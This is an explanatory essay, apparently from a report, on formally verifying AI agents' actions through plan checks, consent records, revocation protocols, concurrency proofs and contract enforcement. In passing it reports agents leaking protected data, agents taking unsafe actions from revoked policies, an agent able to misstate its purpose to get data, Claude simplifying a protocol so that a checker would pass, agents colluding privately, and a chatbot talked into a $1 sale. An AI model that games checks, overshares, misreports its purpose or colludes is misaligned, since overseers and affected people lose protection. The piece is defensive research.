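
A configuration is a finite file, so a scanner doesn't leave inputs untested the way a program test does. The scanner fails because its rule describes how a dangerous setting usually looks, not what the setting allows. A solver can check the permissions themselves. In the wildcard example, it can check whether the repaired policy permits any request to a resource outside an approved list, which someone still has to write. Moving the "\*" doesn't change the result. Cedar's tools make the same comparison, and Alsaid and colleagues recommend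 comparing effective permissions before and after a repair.

Agents also fail such checks because they haven't been told the rules. In *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Jouini (2026) had models write Terraform files for 186 tasks. Each file had to pass Terraform's validation, its planning step and a check against a written policy. With access to documentation and up to three retries, GPT-4o passed 84.4% of the tasks. When it could also read the policy, it passed 93.0%, and its policy failures fell from 14 to three. Agents should therefore be able to read the rules they have to meet, although this will also make it easier for them to satisfy a badly written rule without doing what its author wanted.

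### Checking the whole plan before it runs

A monitor like AgentCore's gateway checks one call at a time. By the time it blocks the sixth refund, the agent has already paid five. In *Return of the Theorem*, programming-language designer Erik Meijer (2026) proposes checking the agent's whole plan before any of it runs. He presented the idea in a conference talk.

In one design, the agent writes its entire plan before acting, as a program in a simple logic of if-then rules. The company writes its business rules in the same logic. An SMT solver then searches for something the plan could do that the rules don't allow. If it finds nothing, the plan runs. Otherwise the agent writes another plan, which takes little effort.

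In Meijer's main example, taken from a real incident, a customer got a car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a car for $1. The plan defines a set of possible deals, each with a customer, a model and a price. The business rules define the set of permitted deals, and the solver checks whether every deal in the first set is also in the second. If the lowest permitted price for that model is $40,000, the plan's $1 deal is outside the permitted set, so the plan does not run.

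The same method can handle the refunds. Suppose the plan is to pay $199 to everyone who complained today. The solver can treat the unknown number of complaints as n and search for a case where 199n > 1,000. It finds n = 6, so the agent has to add a limit. A plan check can also cover rules that a monitor can't enforce exactly. For instance, it could show that every branch that charges a customer also orders the delivery, as long as each step works when the plan runs. For secrecy, Meijer suggests searching the plan for any path from private data to an untrusted destination.

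Requiring a complete plan makes an agent less flexible. Agents are useful partly because they look at the result of one step before choosing the next, and a complete plan has to cover every possible result in advance. An agent could plan in stages, with a check before each one, but the system would then have to carry totals from stage to stage. Otherwise, ten separate plans with one $199 refund each would all pass.

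Meijer calls the check "watertight" because it does not require trusting the model. That holds for the proof, but the protection is only as good as the business rules, which he acknowledges people have to formalise first. His talk contains worked examples but no measurements of how often agents produce plans that pass, or how many useful plans the check would reject.

### Seven requirements for agents that use tools

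Business rules like these cover what an agent does with a tool. Surapani and colleagues also ask whose authority the agent is using. They propose seven requirements and consider which of them someone could state and check formally:

| Requirement | What it demands | Can it be formalised? |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Every tool call traces back to a person through a verified chain | Yes |
| Explicit delegation | The permission states what the agent may do, for whom and for how long | Partly |
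| Narrowing authority | No agent passes on more authority than it received | Yes |
| Aggregation bounds | Combining permitted information reveals no more than the task needs | Only approximately |
| Temporal validity | Permission ends when the task ends or the user withdraws it | Partly |
| Runtime enforcement | Every call passes through an independent check | Yes |
| Tamper-resistant audit | Nobody can secretly alter the record of what happened | Yes |

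The four requirements marked "yes" concern the system's structure. Runtime enforcement, for example, means that no reachable state lets a tool call avoid the check, which a model checker can confirm by exploring a finite model of the system. Surapani and colleagues identify suitable methods but don't write the specifications, so "yes" means that the necessary mathematics exists.

Some rules, such as explicit delegation, can be checked only in part. In one example, a user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. The formal permission covers a flight to Tokyo on that date for at most $1,500, and the agent finds one for $847. A checker can confirm that the booking stays within the permission, but not that the permission matches what the user wanted. A $1,400 ticket would also have passed, because the permission leaves out "cheapest". Records of consent have the same weakness.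 For temporal validity, a checker can tell when a permission expires but not whether the task is finished.

Aggregation bounds are the hardest rules to check automatically. Suppose an agent may see a department's total payroll for any month but no individual salaries. The total was $412,000 in May and $407,500 in June, and the only change was that one person left. Both queries were allowed, but together they reveal that this person earned $4,500 a month. Counting queries, as with refunds, doesn't solve this, because two queries can reveal a salary while thousands of others may reveal nothing. Information-flow methods can track which sources contributed to an answer, but not how much the answer reveals. A strict rule, such as noninterference for every salary, would prevent the leak, but it would also ban the payroll total.

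### "Do no harm"

Agents often receive instructions such as "do no harm" or "act in the customer's interest", but there is no agreed formal statement of either. To write one, people would have to decide which effects count as harm, whose harm counts, and what to compare the result with. For example, if a customer asks a shop's agent for a late refund, a rule against leaving anyone worse off than they hoped would block both refusing and paying, because either the customer or the shop loses money. A rule against leaving anyone worse off than if the agent had done nothing would allow the refusal, but it would also allow the agent to ignore a customer whose order never arrived.

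Software that translates written rules into code can hide how hard it is to formalize vague ones. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that turns an agent's written instructions into Cedar policies and automatically checks them for syntax errors, mismatches with the available tools and contradictions. A policy could pass all these checks even if it omitted the instruction "do no harm" or reduced it to "refunds under $200".

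*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* sets two further conditions for a translation. It must cover every relevant requirement, and the original text must justify every rule. "Do no harm" makes it hard to meet both. Leaving it out breaks the first condition, and replacing it with a particular limit, such as $200, breaks the second because nothing in the text justifies that limit. People can instead agree on narrower rules, such as never deleting the only backup or never sending medical records outside the company. A machine can check these rules, but an agent that obeys them all could still cause harm that they don't cover.

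## Can consent be written as a rule that a machine checks?

The rule "use a customer's data only with the customer's consent" sounds easier to check than "do no harm", and a programmer can write much of it as a formula. A machine can then check that a record of consent exists, what it permits and when it ends. But it can't check how the person came to agree, and consent means little if the person misunderstood the request or couldn't refuse.

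### A formula for consent records

Let each consent record c name a person q, some data d, a purpose p and one or more recipients, and let it have a start and an end. Whenever recipient a uses data d about person q for purpose p at time t, there must be a record c such that:

c names q, d, p and a

start(c) ≤ t ≤ end(c)

q did not revoke c at or before time t

A rule that every use must have a valid consent record is a safety property, because a single use without one is enough to show a breach. Whether a checker detects the breach depends on which events it has access to.

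Suppose Maria, a shop's customer, agrees that two agents may use her purchase history to recommend products until time 10. Agent A belongs to the shop, and agent B belongs to a marketing firm.

| Time | Event | In A's log? | In B's log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maria consents, and the record names A and B | Yes | No |
| 2 | A sends B a copy of her history and of the consent record | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Maria revokes her consent on the shop's website | Yes | No |
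| 5 | B uses its copy to recommend products | No | Yes |

If sending data counts as using it, A's log contains one use, at time 2. The record was valid then, so a check limited to A passes. A check limited to B passes too, because B's copy of the record runs until time 10 and B's log contains no revocation. A check over the whole trace fails, because Maria revoked the record at time 3 and B used the data at time 5. The transfer at time 2 is still allowed because it came before the revocation. Under Article 7(3) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), withdrawing consent likewise doesn't make earlier uses unlawful.

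Combining the logs afterwards reveals the breach but doesn't prevent it. To prevent it, B could check a shared register before each use, or the shop could send B the revocation. A message takes time to arrive, so a practical rule might allow a delay of one time unit. B would then have to stop by time 4, and the use at time 5 would still break the rule. B's copy of the record could instead expire after two time units unless the shop renews it. The shop would refuse to renew it after the revocation, so B's permission would end at time 4 even if no message reached B.

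The checker also has to recognise the data. If B saves the history under another name, or infers from it that Maria is pregnant and stores only that inference, a search for uses of the original file finds nothing. The system therefore has to label copies and anything derived from them, and people have to decide which inferences still count as Maria's data.

### Revoking consent when several agents are involved

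B may also have handed the work to someone else before the revocation arrived. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why an acknowledged cancellation, a revoked access token and a finished process are common but insufficient signs that work has stopped. A queue at another company may already have accepted the job, and a worker there can still carry it out.

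In their protocol, a central ledger first retires the permission so that nobody can issue new work under it. Each service that could act on the permission then installs a fence, which rejects any later action that depends on that permission. The services also have to account for messages in transit, since two services can both report empty queues while a message is travelling between them. The protocol then reports whether the permission is still in use, or that the result is indeterminate. If a service never answers, the result stays indeterminate however long the coordinator waits.

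Zhu and Wang tested this in a small suite without real outside providers. When they only cancelled the task or only retired the permission, an already scheduled action still went through, but the fences blocked it. Their certificate covers only registered services, so it wouldn't cover an unregistered firm if B had passed Maria's history to one. It also doesn't undo anything that happened before the fences were in place.

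Revocation can also go too far. If Maria also gave the marketing firm separate consent through its own website, B's use at time 5 is allowed. *ResidualAuth* (2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a data export before the organisation revokes its grant to the agent's manager. The export should go ahead only if an independent grant still supports it. Two systems can have identical current permissions but different grants behind them, so a checker that stores only current permissions can't determine which ones should survive a revocation. It needs enough of the history to show who granted what. *VERA* (2026) requires a revocation to name the exact delegation being withdrawn, and to leave an agent active if another valid delegation supports it.

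Even a revocation that reaches an agent's memory may have no effect. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five memory systems that let agents keep information between sessions. They gave each system an old policy and its replacement. In one scenario, the old policy allowed the company to send personal data to outside vendors and the new one banned it. None of the five systems enforced revocation in every case. Two systems returned both policies, one of them only under a non-default setting. Both systems ranked the revoked policy above the current one in every scenario, and agents then took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The records were company policies, not personal consents, but a consent stored this way could fail similarly.

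### Anumati

*Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a format for consent records between agents. The paper is an April 2026 preprint by a single independent researcher, and the format is not an established standard. It records a different kind of consent from Maria's, in which an agent calling another accepts that agent's terms of use on behalf of the person or company the caller works for.

The model has three parts:

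- A *PolicyDocument* contains the called agent's terms as separate clauses, such as a ban on combining data from several sessions to profile people's behaviour. Each version has a hash, so nobody can quietly change its text.
- A *ConsentRecord* states, for every clause in one version, whether the calling agent understood it and whether it disputes it. The called agent blocks any function governed by a disputed clause.
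- An *AdherenceEvent* records a decision about one attempted action, with the clause consulted and a reason in ordinary language.

Kadaboina described the life of a consent in TLA+, a language for modelling how a system's state changes, and ran a model checker on seven safety properties and two liveness properties. One safety property is that an agent never calls a function without a consent record, and one liveness property is that an outdated consent eventually leads to a new one. All nine properties held for a single pair of agents, with at most three policy versions, two versions of the calling agent's configuration and four adherence events per consent. Kadaboina acknowledges that this does not prove the properties hold for larger numbers.

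The model doesn't cover Maria's case. Its seven states include one for consent that a new policy or a changed agent has made outdated, but none for consent that a person withdraws. The property about consent records is also weak as worded, because it requires only that some record in the chain show full or partial acceptance of the terms. Records are never deleted, so an acceptance at time 1 would still satisfy the property after a rejection at time 4. The model may have another way to block calls after a rejection, but checking this property wouldn't reveal a failure to block them.

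A logged reason doesn't prove that the agent honoured the clause. In Kadaboina's demonstration, the system refused a call whose stated purpose was behavioural profiling and allowed one for statistical analysis. The calling agent states its own purpose, so it could write "statistical analysis", receive the data and build profiles anyway, and the log would show no violation. In a stricter mode the called agent makes the decision, but it still relies on the stated purpose and can't check how the data is used afterwards.

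Kadaboina acknowledges that the model assumes good faith, and argues that a false record would at least make bad faith easier to show in a dispute. That is a fair defence of keeping such logs, but the preprint's claim that they prove compliance goes too far.

### Privacy norms as formulas

Researchers were writing privacy rules as formulas long before AI agents existed. They started from *contextual integrity*, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits its context. For example, a patient's diagnosis may properly go to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) lists the five parameters of a privacy norm: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, its type, and the condition under which it may flow. Consent and confidentiality are two such conditions.

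Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, turned parts of the theory into temporal logic, which can express rules about past and future events. Nissenbaum was one of the four authors. In a 2011 follow-up, Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, wrote out a norm modelled on HIPAA, the US health privacy law. In slightly simplified notation, it applies whenever:

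sends(p₁, p₂, m, t) and m contains information of type i about person q

At least one of these conditions must then hold:

i is not health information

p₂ is q's doctor at time t, and the purpose of m is treatment

q consented to this transmission at some time t′ < t

The last condition doesn't mention revocation, so in the earlier trace, Maria's consent at time 1 would satisfy it when her data is sent at time 5. Datta and colleagues meant the norm as a simple illustration, and their logic can also require that nobody revoked the consent between t′ and t.

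The norm also shows that a general privacy rule can't require consent for every use. HIPAA allows hospitals to disclose health information for treatment, so a gate that always required a consent record could keep an unconscious patient's history from the doctor treating them. For psychotherapy notes, however, section 164.508(a)(2) of the HIPAA rules requires the patient's authorisation, with some exceptions. In Datta and colleagues' scheme, a disclosure must satisfy at least one rule that permits it and every restriction that applies. Cedar's "permit" and "forbid" policies work in much the same way.

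Their checker leaves some questions to people. Suppose a hospital sends a record to Dr Lee. The staff database confirms that Lee is the patient's doctor, and the complete consent log has no entry for the transfer. The health-information and consent conditions both fail, and half of the treatment condition holds. The checker therefore reduces the norm to whether the purpose was treatment, and sends that question to a human auditor. It also sends the auditor questions about beliefs, such as whether a hospital suspected that a patient died as a result of a crime. Treating every unknown as a pass would hide this uncertainty. Datta and colleagues used the method to check simulated logs against the entire HIPAA Privacy Rule.

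### Contextual integrity for AI agents

Agents often share information that doesn't belong in the context. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 office tasks, such as sending a hiring manager an update on a candidate without including the background check. On a single attempt, the agents leaked protected information in 32.5% to 94.4% of the tasks. The researchers worded the tasks to make oversharing tempting without asking for it, so leaks may be less common in ordinary use. The agents protected credit card numbers much better than personal preferences, which suggests they recognise typical secrets more reliably than they judge the context.

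Other agents can make this worse. *Got a Secret?* (2026) found that agents became more likely to treat sensitive details as shareable after seeing other agents disclose theirs.

In *Privacy Conductor*, Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) put a gate between an AI assistant and a store of documents. The gate, rather than the model, decides whether a requester can open a document. It checks the requester's role, whether that role applies in the current context, and whether the requester has an authorised relationship with the person concerned. A nurse, for example, can open the chart of a patient in her care but not another patient's. The gate doesn't read the wording of the request, so clever phrasing can't change the result. It followed its policy on all 2,520 combinations of requester and document in an artificial clinic.

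The gate still depends on the labels that describe each document and list who may receive it. When language models wrote the labels, they chose the right sensitivity level for 78% to 86% of documents but got the list of permitted recipients right for as few as 23%. Labelling the same documents five times with the same request changed between 13 and 124 access decisions, depending on the model and its settings. On 214 cases drawn from HIPAA court decisions, the most accurate configuration still permitted 11 of 20 prohibited disclosures. Thornton and colleagues conclude that accountable people should write the policy.

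Their gate doesn't check consent separately. A label can mark a document as dependent on consent, but access is based only on roles, relationships and sensitivity. If a patient withdraws consent, access continues until someone updates the list of recipients or the requester's relationship to the patient.

### Understanding and freedom to refuse

Article 4(11) of the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Software can check some signs of these conditions.

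The shop could check that Maria was *informed* by requiring her to answer questions about the notice before it creates a record. A checker can confirm that she answered correctly, but she may have guessed, or the questions may have missed what would matter to her. Without such questions, a record is weak evidence of understanding. Kadaboina built a consent system for a consumer technology company that stored which version of the terms each person had accepted, and people spent a median of under four seconds on the acceptance screen. Making them stay longer wouldn't help much, since they can leave the page open without reading it. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that clearer notices can't solve the problem, because notice-and-consent wrongly assumes that people can understand all the relevant facts when they agree.

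There is a better proxy for whether a user is free to refuse. Article 7(4) of the GDPR gives particular weight to whether a service requires users to consent to data uses it doesn't need. A tester can run the software twice, once with Maria consenting and once with her refusing, and check that every function that doesn't need the data works the same both times. A similar test can be written for US children's privacy rules. According to EdLaw's copy of the rules, operators must tell parents that they can allow the collection and use of a child's data without allowing its disclosure to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. A checker can require separate records for the two permissions. But no such test detects pressure outside the software, such as a manager asking an employee to agree.

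### Later steps and vague purposes

People also agree to tasks without foreseeing the steps an agent will take. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that gives a user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table, and moves on to another. The first restaurant now has an address it doesn't need. The gate could require a list of approved recipients and ask the user again before the agent shares the address with anyone else. But a short list would interrupt people so often that they click "yes" out of habit, as they do with cookie banners, while a long one would have them approve restaurants they have never considered.

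A list of recipients also doesn't cover what they can infer from the data. Jenkins and colleagues mention a pet-care assistant whose delivery schedule reveals when a home is empty. A rule can ban that inference only after someone has thought of it.

Rules usually replace vague purposes with a fixed list, which may divide broad purposes into narrower ones. Datta and colleagues, for example, treat a blood test as part of treatment, so permission for treatment covers it. A checker can compare the stated purpose of each use with the list, but it can't confirm that the statement is true. A listed purpose may also be too broad. If Maria consented to "improving our services", almost any use would pass the check.

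### Groups and people nobody asked

Some data belongs to several people. Before an agent summarises a chat between five friends for an outside company, the gate could require a valid record of consent from each of them, but this gives every member a veto. It could instead require consent from only three of the five, but this exposes the data of the two who refused. Both rules are equally easy to check. There is no mathematical reason to prefer either rule, and the friends may never have agreed on how to decide.

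The checker also needs a complete list of the people concerned. If the chat mentions a neighbour's illness but the label names only the five friends, the formula doesn't require the neighbour's consent. A stricter gate could look for every identifiable person and block the data unless each has a consent record. It would miss people the software doesn't recognise, and it would block many ordinary messages, since people often mention others without asking them. It also wouldn't help people whom an agent affects without using their data.

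Contextual integrity is another substitute, because its norms can protect people who were never asked. The gate could forbid sending health information from a private chat to any company, whoever consented. A checker can enforce that rule, but the neighbour loses any say, including the chance to agree. Someone also has to judge whether the norm is a good one. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, a norm is legitimate insofar as it supports the purposes and values of its context, and no formula determines whether it does.

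For AI agents, even the context may be unclear, because one instruction can lead an agent through a private chat, a shop and a medical service. Jenkins and colleagues report that 30 experts at a workshop in March 2026 still disagreed about whether to revise, supplement or replace contextual integrity for such systems.

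## Can rules for several agents working at once be proved?

In the example of Maria's consent, each agent's log passed the check, and the breach was visible only in the combined record. Similarly, two software changes can each have a valid proof but break a rule when both are applied.

### Two servers and two valid proofs

Suppose a company runs its website on two servers, A and B, and requires at least one of them to be up at all times. Both need a security update, and a server has to stop while it installs one. Agent 1 looks after A and agent 2 looks after B. Agent 1 sees that both servers are running and proves:

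if A and B are up, then after A stops, B is up

Agent 2 proves the same statement with the letters swapped. The gate accepts both proofs, both agents stop their servers, and the website goes down.

Both proofs are correct, but each covers a single action taken while both servers are up. Each holds only if nothing else changes between when the agent checks the system and when it acts. By the time the second server stops, the first is already down, so the second proof no longer applies. The function that splits a payment didn't have this problem because nothing else could change its inputs while it ran.

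Ordinary automation already fails like this. AWS traced its large October 2025 outage to a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order. The software that manages internet addresses for its DynamoDB database left the address record for a whole region empty and couldn't repair it. According to the blog post *aws postmotem*, one program checked only once whether its plan was current, got delayed, and then applied it after another program had switched to a newer one.

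### One change at a time

The simplest remedy is for the gate to handle requests in a queue. It checks agent 1's proof against the current state, stops A, and records that A is down. Then it turns to agent 2, whose obligation is now:

if A is down and B is up, then after B stops, at least one server is up

This is false, so agent 2 can't prove it and has to wait until A is running again.

The check and the action must form a single step that nothing can interrupt. If the gate approves both requests and lets the agents act later, the race condition returns. The same applies to the shop's daily refund limit of $1,000. If the shop has already refunded $800 and two agents each request $150, either request alone would bring the total to $950, but both would bring it to $1,100.

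Agents can still prepare their proofs in parallel. The gate can number the versions of the state and reject any proof about an outdated version. But every change then invalidates all the waiting proofs, so an agent that takes a long time to find a proof may never get one accepted. Agents can reduce this problem by proving statements that depend on less of the state. For example, "If A is up, then after B stops, A is up" assumes only that A is up, so the gate can accept the proof as long as that is still true, whatever else has changed.

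### Locks

With locks, an agent reserves what it needs before looking at the system and releases it after acting. Any other agent that wants the same lock has to wait. But if agent 1 locks only A and agent 2 locks only B, each gets its lock immediately, sees two running servers and stops one. Each agent needs both locks because the rule concerns both servers.

This can cause deadlock. For example, agent 1 may hold the lock on A and wait for B while agent 2 holds B and waits for A, so neither can continue. The usual solution is to make every agent take its locks in the same fixed order, such as alphabetical. To see why this works, suppose some agents are waiting for each other in a circle. The agent holding the circle's last lock in that order must be waiting for an earlier one. But agents may only request locks that come later than those they hold, so no such circle can exist.

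An agent may also crash while holding a lock. A lease, which is a lock that expires unless its holder renews it, prevents other agents from waiting forever. The servers then have to reject commands sent under an expired lease, because the agent may only have been slow and may still be sending them.

### Rely-guarantee reasoning

Queues and locks make agents wait, but programs can also change shared data at the same time. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Cliff Jones developed a way to reason about such programs. *Generalised rely-guarantee concurrency* (Hayes, 2016) defines its two main conditions. A *rely condition* is an assumption about every step that other programs take, and a *guarantee condition* is a commitment about every step the program itself takes. Both relate the state before a step to the state after it.

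Proofs about several agents fit together only if each agent's guarantee implies what the others rely on. In the server example, the original proofs amount to this:

agent 1 relies on: if B is up before another agent's step, B is up after it

agent 2 guarantees: none of its steps changes A

Agent 2's guarantee allows it to stop server B, so the guarantee doesn't imply the condition agent 1 relies on. A checker that compares the two conditions finds the conflict before any server is stopped.

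The company could have agent 2 promise never to stop B, but then B would never get its update. A better solution is for both agents to promise to stop a server only in a step that also confirms the other is up. Every step by either agent then preserves "at least one server is up". In rely-guarantee terms, this condition is *stable* because no step the other agent may take can make it false. Agent 1's original proof depended on "B is up", which is not stable because agent 2 may stop B.

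The main advantage is that the proofs stay separate. When the company adds a third agent, it has to compare that agent's conditions with those of the other two but doesn't have to redo their proofs. Researchers are still extending the method. For example, *Distributive Laws for Parallel Composition in Rely-Guarantee Concurrency* (2026) studies rules for splitting such conditions between parallel programs, much as x(y + z) = xy + xz splits a product.

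A guarantee restricts single steps, so a monitor can hold a language model to it in the same way as to a permission rule.

### Trying every order

A model checker searches the possible orders of events for a bad one. In the server example, each agent takes two steps. It checks whether the other server is up, then stops its own if it was. The two agents' four steps can happen in six orders, called *interleavings*. In two of them, one agent finishes before the other checks, so the second agent leaves its server running. In the other four, both agents check before either acts, and the website goes down. Tests could easily miss this failure if the agents rarely work at the same moment.

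Two agents with ten steps each can interleave their steps in 184,756 orders, and three such agents can do so in more than five trillion. TLC, the model checker for the modelling language TLA+, begins at the starting state, works out every step that any agent could take next, and checks the rule in each new state. If two orders lead to the same state, TLC explores what follows only once, so it doesn't have to follow every order separately. When it finds a breach, it reports the steps that led there.

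The number of states can still grow exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with ten states each have 10¹⁰ (10 billion) possible combinations, and an eleventh agent multiplies that by ten. Messages add more states, since a single queue that holds up to three messages of four kinds has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 possible contents.

Many combinations never occur, and some checkers also use symmetry. If the ten agents are interchangeable, only the number of agents in each state matters, which leaves 92,378 combinations. But agents with different jobs aren't interchangeable. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, included no study that used model checking on realistic long tasks, where a plan may involve hundreds of actions. Researchers therefore check small models, such as the single pair of agents in Anumati, the consent protocol, but a result for a few agents doesn't automatically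 hold for more.

### TraceFix

Small models can still be useful. In *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 designed the rules by which a team of agents shares its work. From a plain English description, Claude listed the agents, locks and message channels and wrote out each agent's steps. TLC then checked for deadlocks, two agents holding the same lock, locks never released and messages never read. If it found a problem, Claude used the counterexample to correct the rules.

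If a reviewing agent may either approve a draft or ask for changes, TLC explores both possibilities, however unlikely one is. The method therefore doesn't require predicting what a language model will decide.

Xia and colleagues wrote 48 tasks for teams of three to seven agents. Thirty protocols passed the first time, and the rest passed after at most four repairs. Of the 16 hardest, only four passed the first time. The models ranged from 30 states to 7.7 million, and TLC checked each in under a minute. Claude handled locks well because it reliably put them in alphabetical order. Messages caused more trouble. In one recurring fault, an agent whose tool had failed sent an extra message, but the coordinating agent had quit after receiving the number it expected, so no agent read the extra one.

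The researchers then had weaker models carry out the tasks in simulations. On 15 tasks, they compared verified protocols with versions that had failed the check. Deadlock or livelock, in which agents stay busy without making progress, ended 31.1% of the runs with unverified protocols and 14.1% of those with verified ones.

A verified protocol has no deadlocks within the limits that TLC explored, but the agents didn't always follow it. They received their steps as instructions in a prompt. A monitor blocked any use of a lock or channel that the protocol didn't declare, but it didn't check the order of the steps. (TLC hadn't checked for livelock at all.)

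A larger comparison covered all 48 tasks, with 432 runs for each arrangement. These are the results for GPT-5 mini:

| How the agents coordinated | Runs that met every objective | Deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol in the prompt, with the monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Verified protocol in the prompt, without the monitor | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A mediator controlled all locks and messages | 44.7% | 4.5% |
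| Group chat only | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The mediator prevented the most deadlocks, but fewer than half of its runs met every objective, because it couldn't adapt when a tool failed. Strictly enforcing a correct protocol may therefore be a poor choice if the protocol doesn't cover common problems.

Some repairs also made the protocol less faithful to the task. When TLC ran out of time, Claude sometimes simplified the protocol's branches and retries until the check finished. The result then held for the simplified protocol, which could lack behaviour that the task needed.

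Other researchers avoid exploring all the states. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) describes the messages between agents in a structured form that rules out deadlocks before the agents start, but can't guarantee that their answers are right. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) checks individual messages against rules during a negotiation, which is fast enough for live use but proves nothing about situations that haven't occurred.

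### "Never both" and "eventually one"

"The agents never both have their servers down" is a safety property, so an invariant is enough to prove it. The proof doesn't depend on how fast the agents act, or on whether they act at all.

The company also wants its updates, so it needs a liveness property, a rule that one of the agents eventually stops its server. Two idle agents would break this rule while still satisfying the first. Many proof methods ignore this difference. The textbook *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) gives the example of a program that loops forever and changes nothing. In the textbook's version of rely-guarantee reasoning, one can prove that even the condition "false" holds when this program finishes, because it never finishes.

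A liveness proof needs assumptions about *fairness*, since an agent that never gets a turn can't act. Weak fairness means that if a step stays possible, the agent eventually takes it. This isn't enough for an agent waiting for a lock that others keep taking and releasing, because taking the lock doesn't stay possible. Strong fairness covers this case, since it means that the agent eventually takes any step that becomes possible infinitely often.

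A queue for the lock makes it easier to prove that every waiting agent gets a turn. Each time the holder releases the lock, the number of agents ahead of a waiting agent falls by one, so it eventually reaches zero. But this assumes that every holder eventually releases the lock, which a crashed agent won't do.

Time limits help, but an agent that takes too long may have crashed or just be slow. In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one participant may crash, no protocol without randomness can guarantee that the others always reach agreement. Practical systems therefore assume that delays eventually stay within some limit, or they use randomness. With AI agents, one must also assume that an agent won't stop early because it has misjudged the task as complete.

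Even with fairness and reliable machines, updates may never finish if agents keep yielding to each other. Suppose each of two agents withdraws its request whenever it sees one from the other, then tries again. Both agents keep getting turns, but neither server ever gets its update. A rule such as "agent 1 goes first" solves this.

Xia and colleagues didn't check liveness, because some loops are legitimate. For example, a reviewer may keep rejecting a bad draft. People often replace a liveness rule with a deadline, such as "A has its update by Friday", which makes it a safety property. It is still hard to prove that the deadline will be met if that depends on an agent that may not act.

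### Proof-Carrying Contracts

*Proof-Carrying Contracts*, from October 2026, describes a way to hold an agent to an agreement without having to trust the agent, by applying the idea behind proof-carrying code to every tool call. Two parties sign a formal contract with clauses that must hold at every moment, and usually a goal and a deadline. The agent doing the work runs inside a sealed environment called the Airlock, which holds whatever the contract protects and is the agent's only way to act on it. Before each call, the Airlock uses the contract, a description of what the tool can do, and the information visible to the agent to determine what the agent must prove. It runs the call only if the proof is valid.

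In the main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange three hotel nights and a visa. The contract limits spending to €2,000, allows the passport to go only to the consulate, and requires every hotel to be rated at least 7. The Airlock holds the agency's €300 fee. It rejects a booking at a hotel that pays the agency a commission but has no qualifying rating, and a call to send the passport to an address from a malicious email. The agent can't prove that either call respects the contract, so the Airlock doesn't have to detect the conflict of interest or the attack.

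Under the contract, the agent can choose its own plan as long as it proves that each booking keeps the total within €2,000. It could spend €900 on the first night and €500 on each of the other two, for a total of €1,900. A simpler system might protect the budget by limiting each night to €600, which would forbid this plan. Once the agent proves that the bookings are confirmed and the visa granted, the Airlock pays the fee. The family can't withhold it, so the contract also protects the agency.

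The Airlock can also act on its own, which is how it enforces deadlines and limits on continuing costs. Suppose an agent runs cloud computing jobs with a budget B. Let b be the bill so far, r the highest rate at which it can grow, h the time needed to stop the jobs, and p the time until the Airlock next checks. The Airlock may wait only if:

b + r(p + h) ≤ B

In one example, the budget is $100, the jobs together cost up to $2 a minute and take five minutes to stop, and the Airlock, which can stop them without the agent's cooperation, checks the bill every ten minutes. It has to stop the jobs if the bill is above $70. If the bill is exactly $70, it can wait until the next check, when the bill will be at most $90, and still stop the jobs before the bill exceeds $100.

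The central theorem is that the clauses hold from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever the agent does. This assumes, among other things, that the proof checker is sound, the Airlock isolates the agent, and the tool descriptions cover everything that can happen during a call. Another theorem shows that the fee is paid only if the goal has been met. Neither theorem guarantees that the agent books the trip. If the agent fails to book it, the Airlock starts closing the contract early enough to meet the deadline and refunds the fee.

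*Proof-Carrying Contracts* contains worked examples and proofs, which its researchers also checked in Lean, but no experiments. It leaves open whether agents can find the proofs before the information they rely on is out of date, and whether the agents would complete enough useful work to justify the overhead. Answering these questions takes experiments, because an Airlock that rejected every call would still satisfy the central theorem.

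The theorems also apply only to one acting agent under one contract. A second paper is meant to deal with several agents that share resources. For now, anything another agent does counts as an outside change, and the tool descriptions have to allow for it, much as a rely condition does. If other people may withdraw up to $300 from an account that holds $1,000, the agent can prove that the account covers a $700 payment but not an $800 one.

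This approach would keep the website up but block the updates. Suppose agents 1 and 2 each had their own Airlock. An accurate description of "stop A" would have to allow for agent 2 stopping B at the same time. Neither agent could then prove that the website stays up, so both servers would keep running without their updates. If the descriptions left out the other agent, both proofs would succeed and the website could go down. A shared Airlock would probably solve the problem, because it runs one call at a time and rejects any request that relies on information from before the last call, but the published theorems don't cover that case.

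### People outside the protocol, and good faith

A proof about coordination covers only the people and agents whose actions the protocol controls. A technician with an administrator's password can still stop B by hand while agent 1 is updating A. Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake* presents a program that binds agents to their commitments to cooperate, with proofs in Lean, but all the agents have to act through it. The company can reduce the risk by letting only the gate hold the passwords for its servers, but it has no such control over another company's staff.

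Participants can also communicate in ways the model leaves out. Two agents bidding for a contract could agree on prices by private email while every formal bid follows the rules. Enforceable agreements may make such collusion easier. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* points out that credible commitments can support harmful coordination against people outside the agreement.

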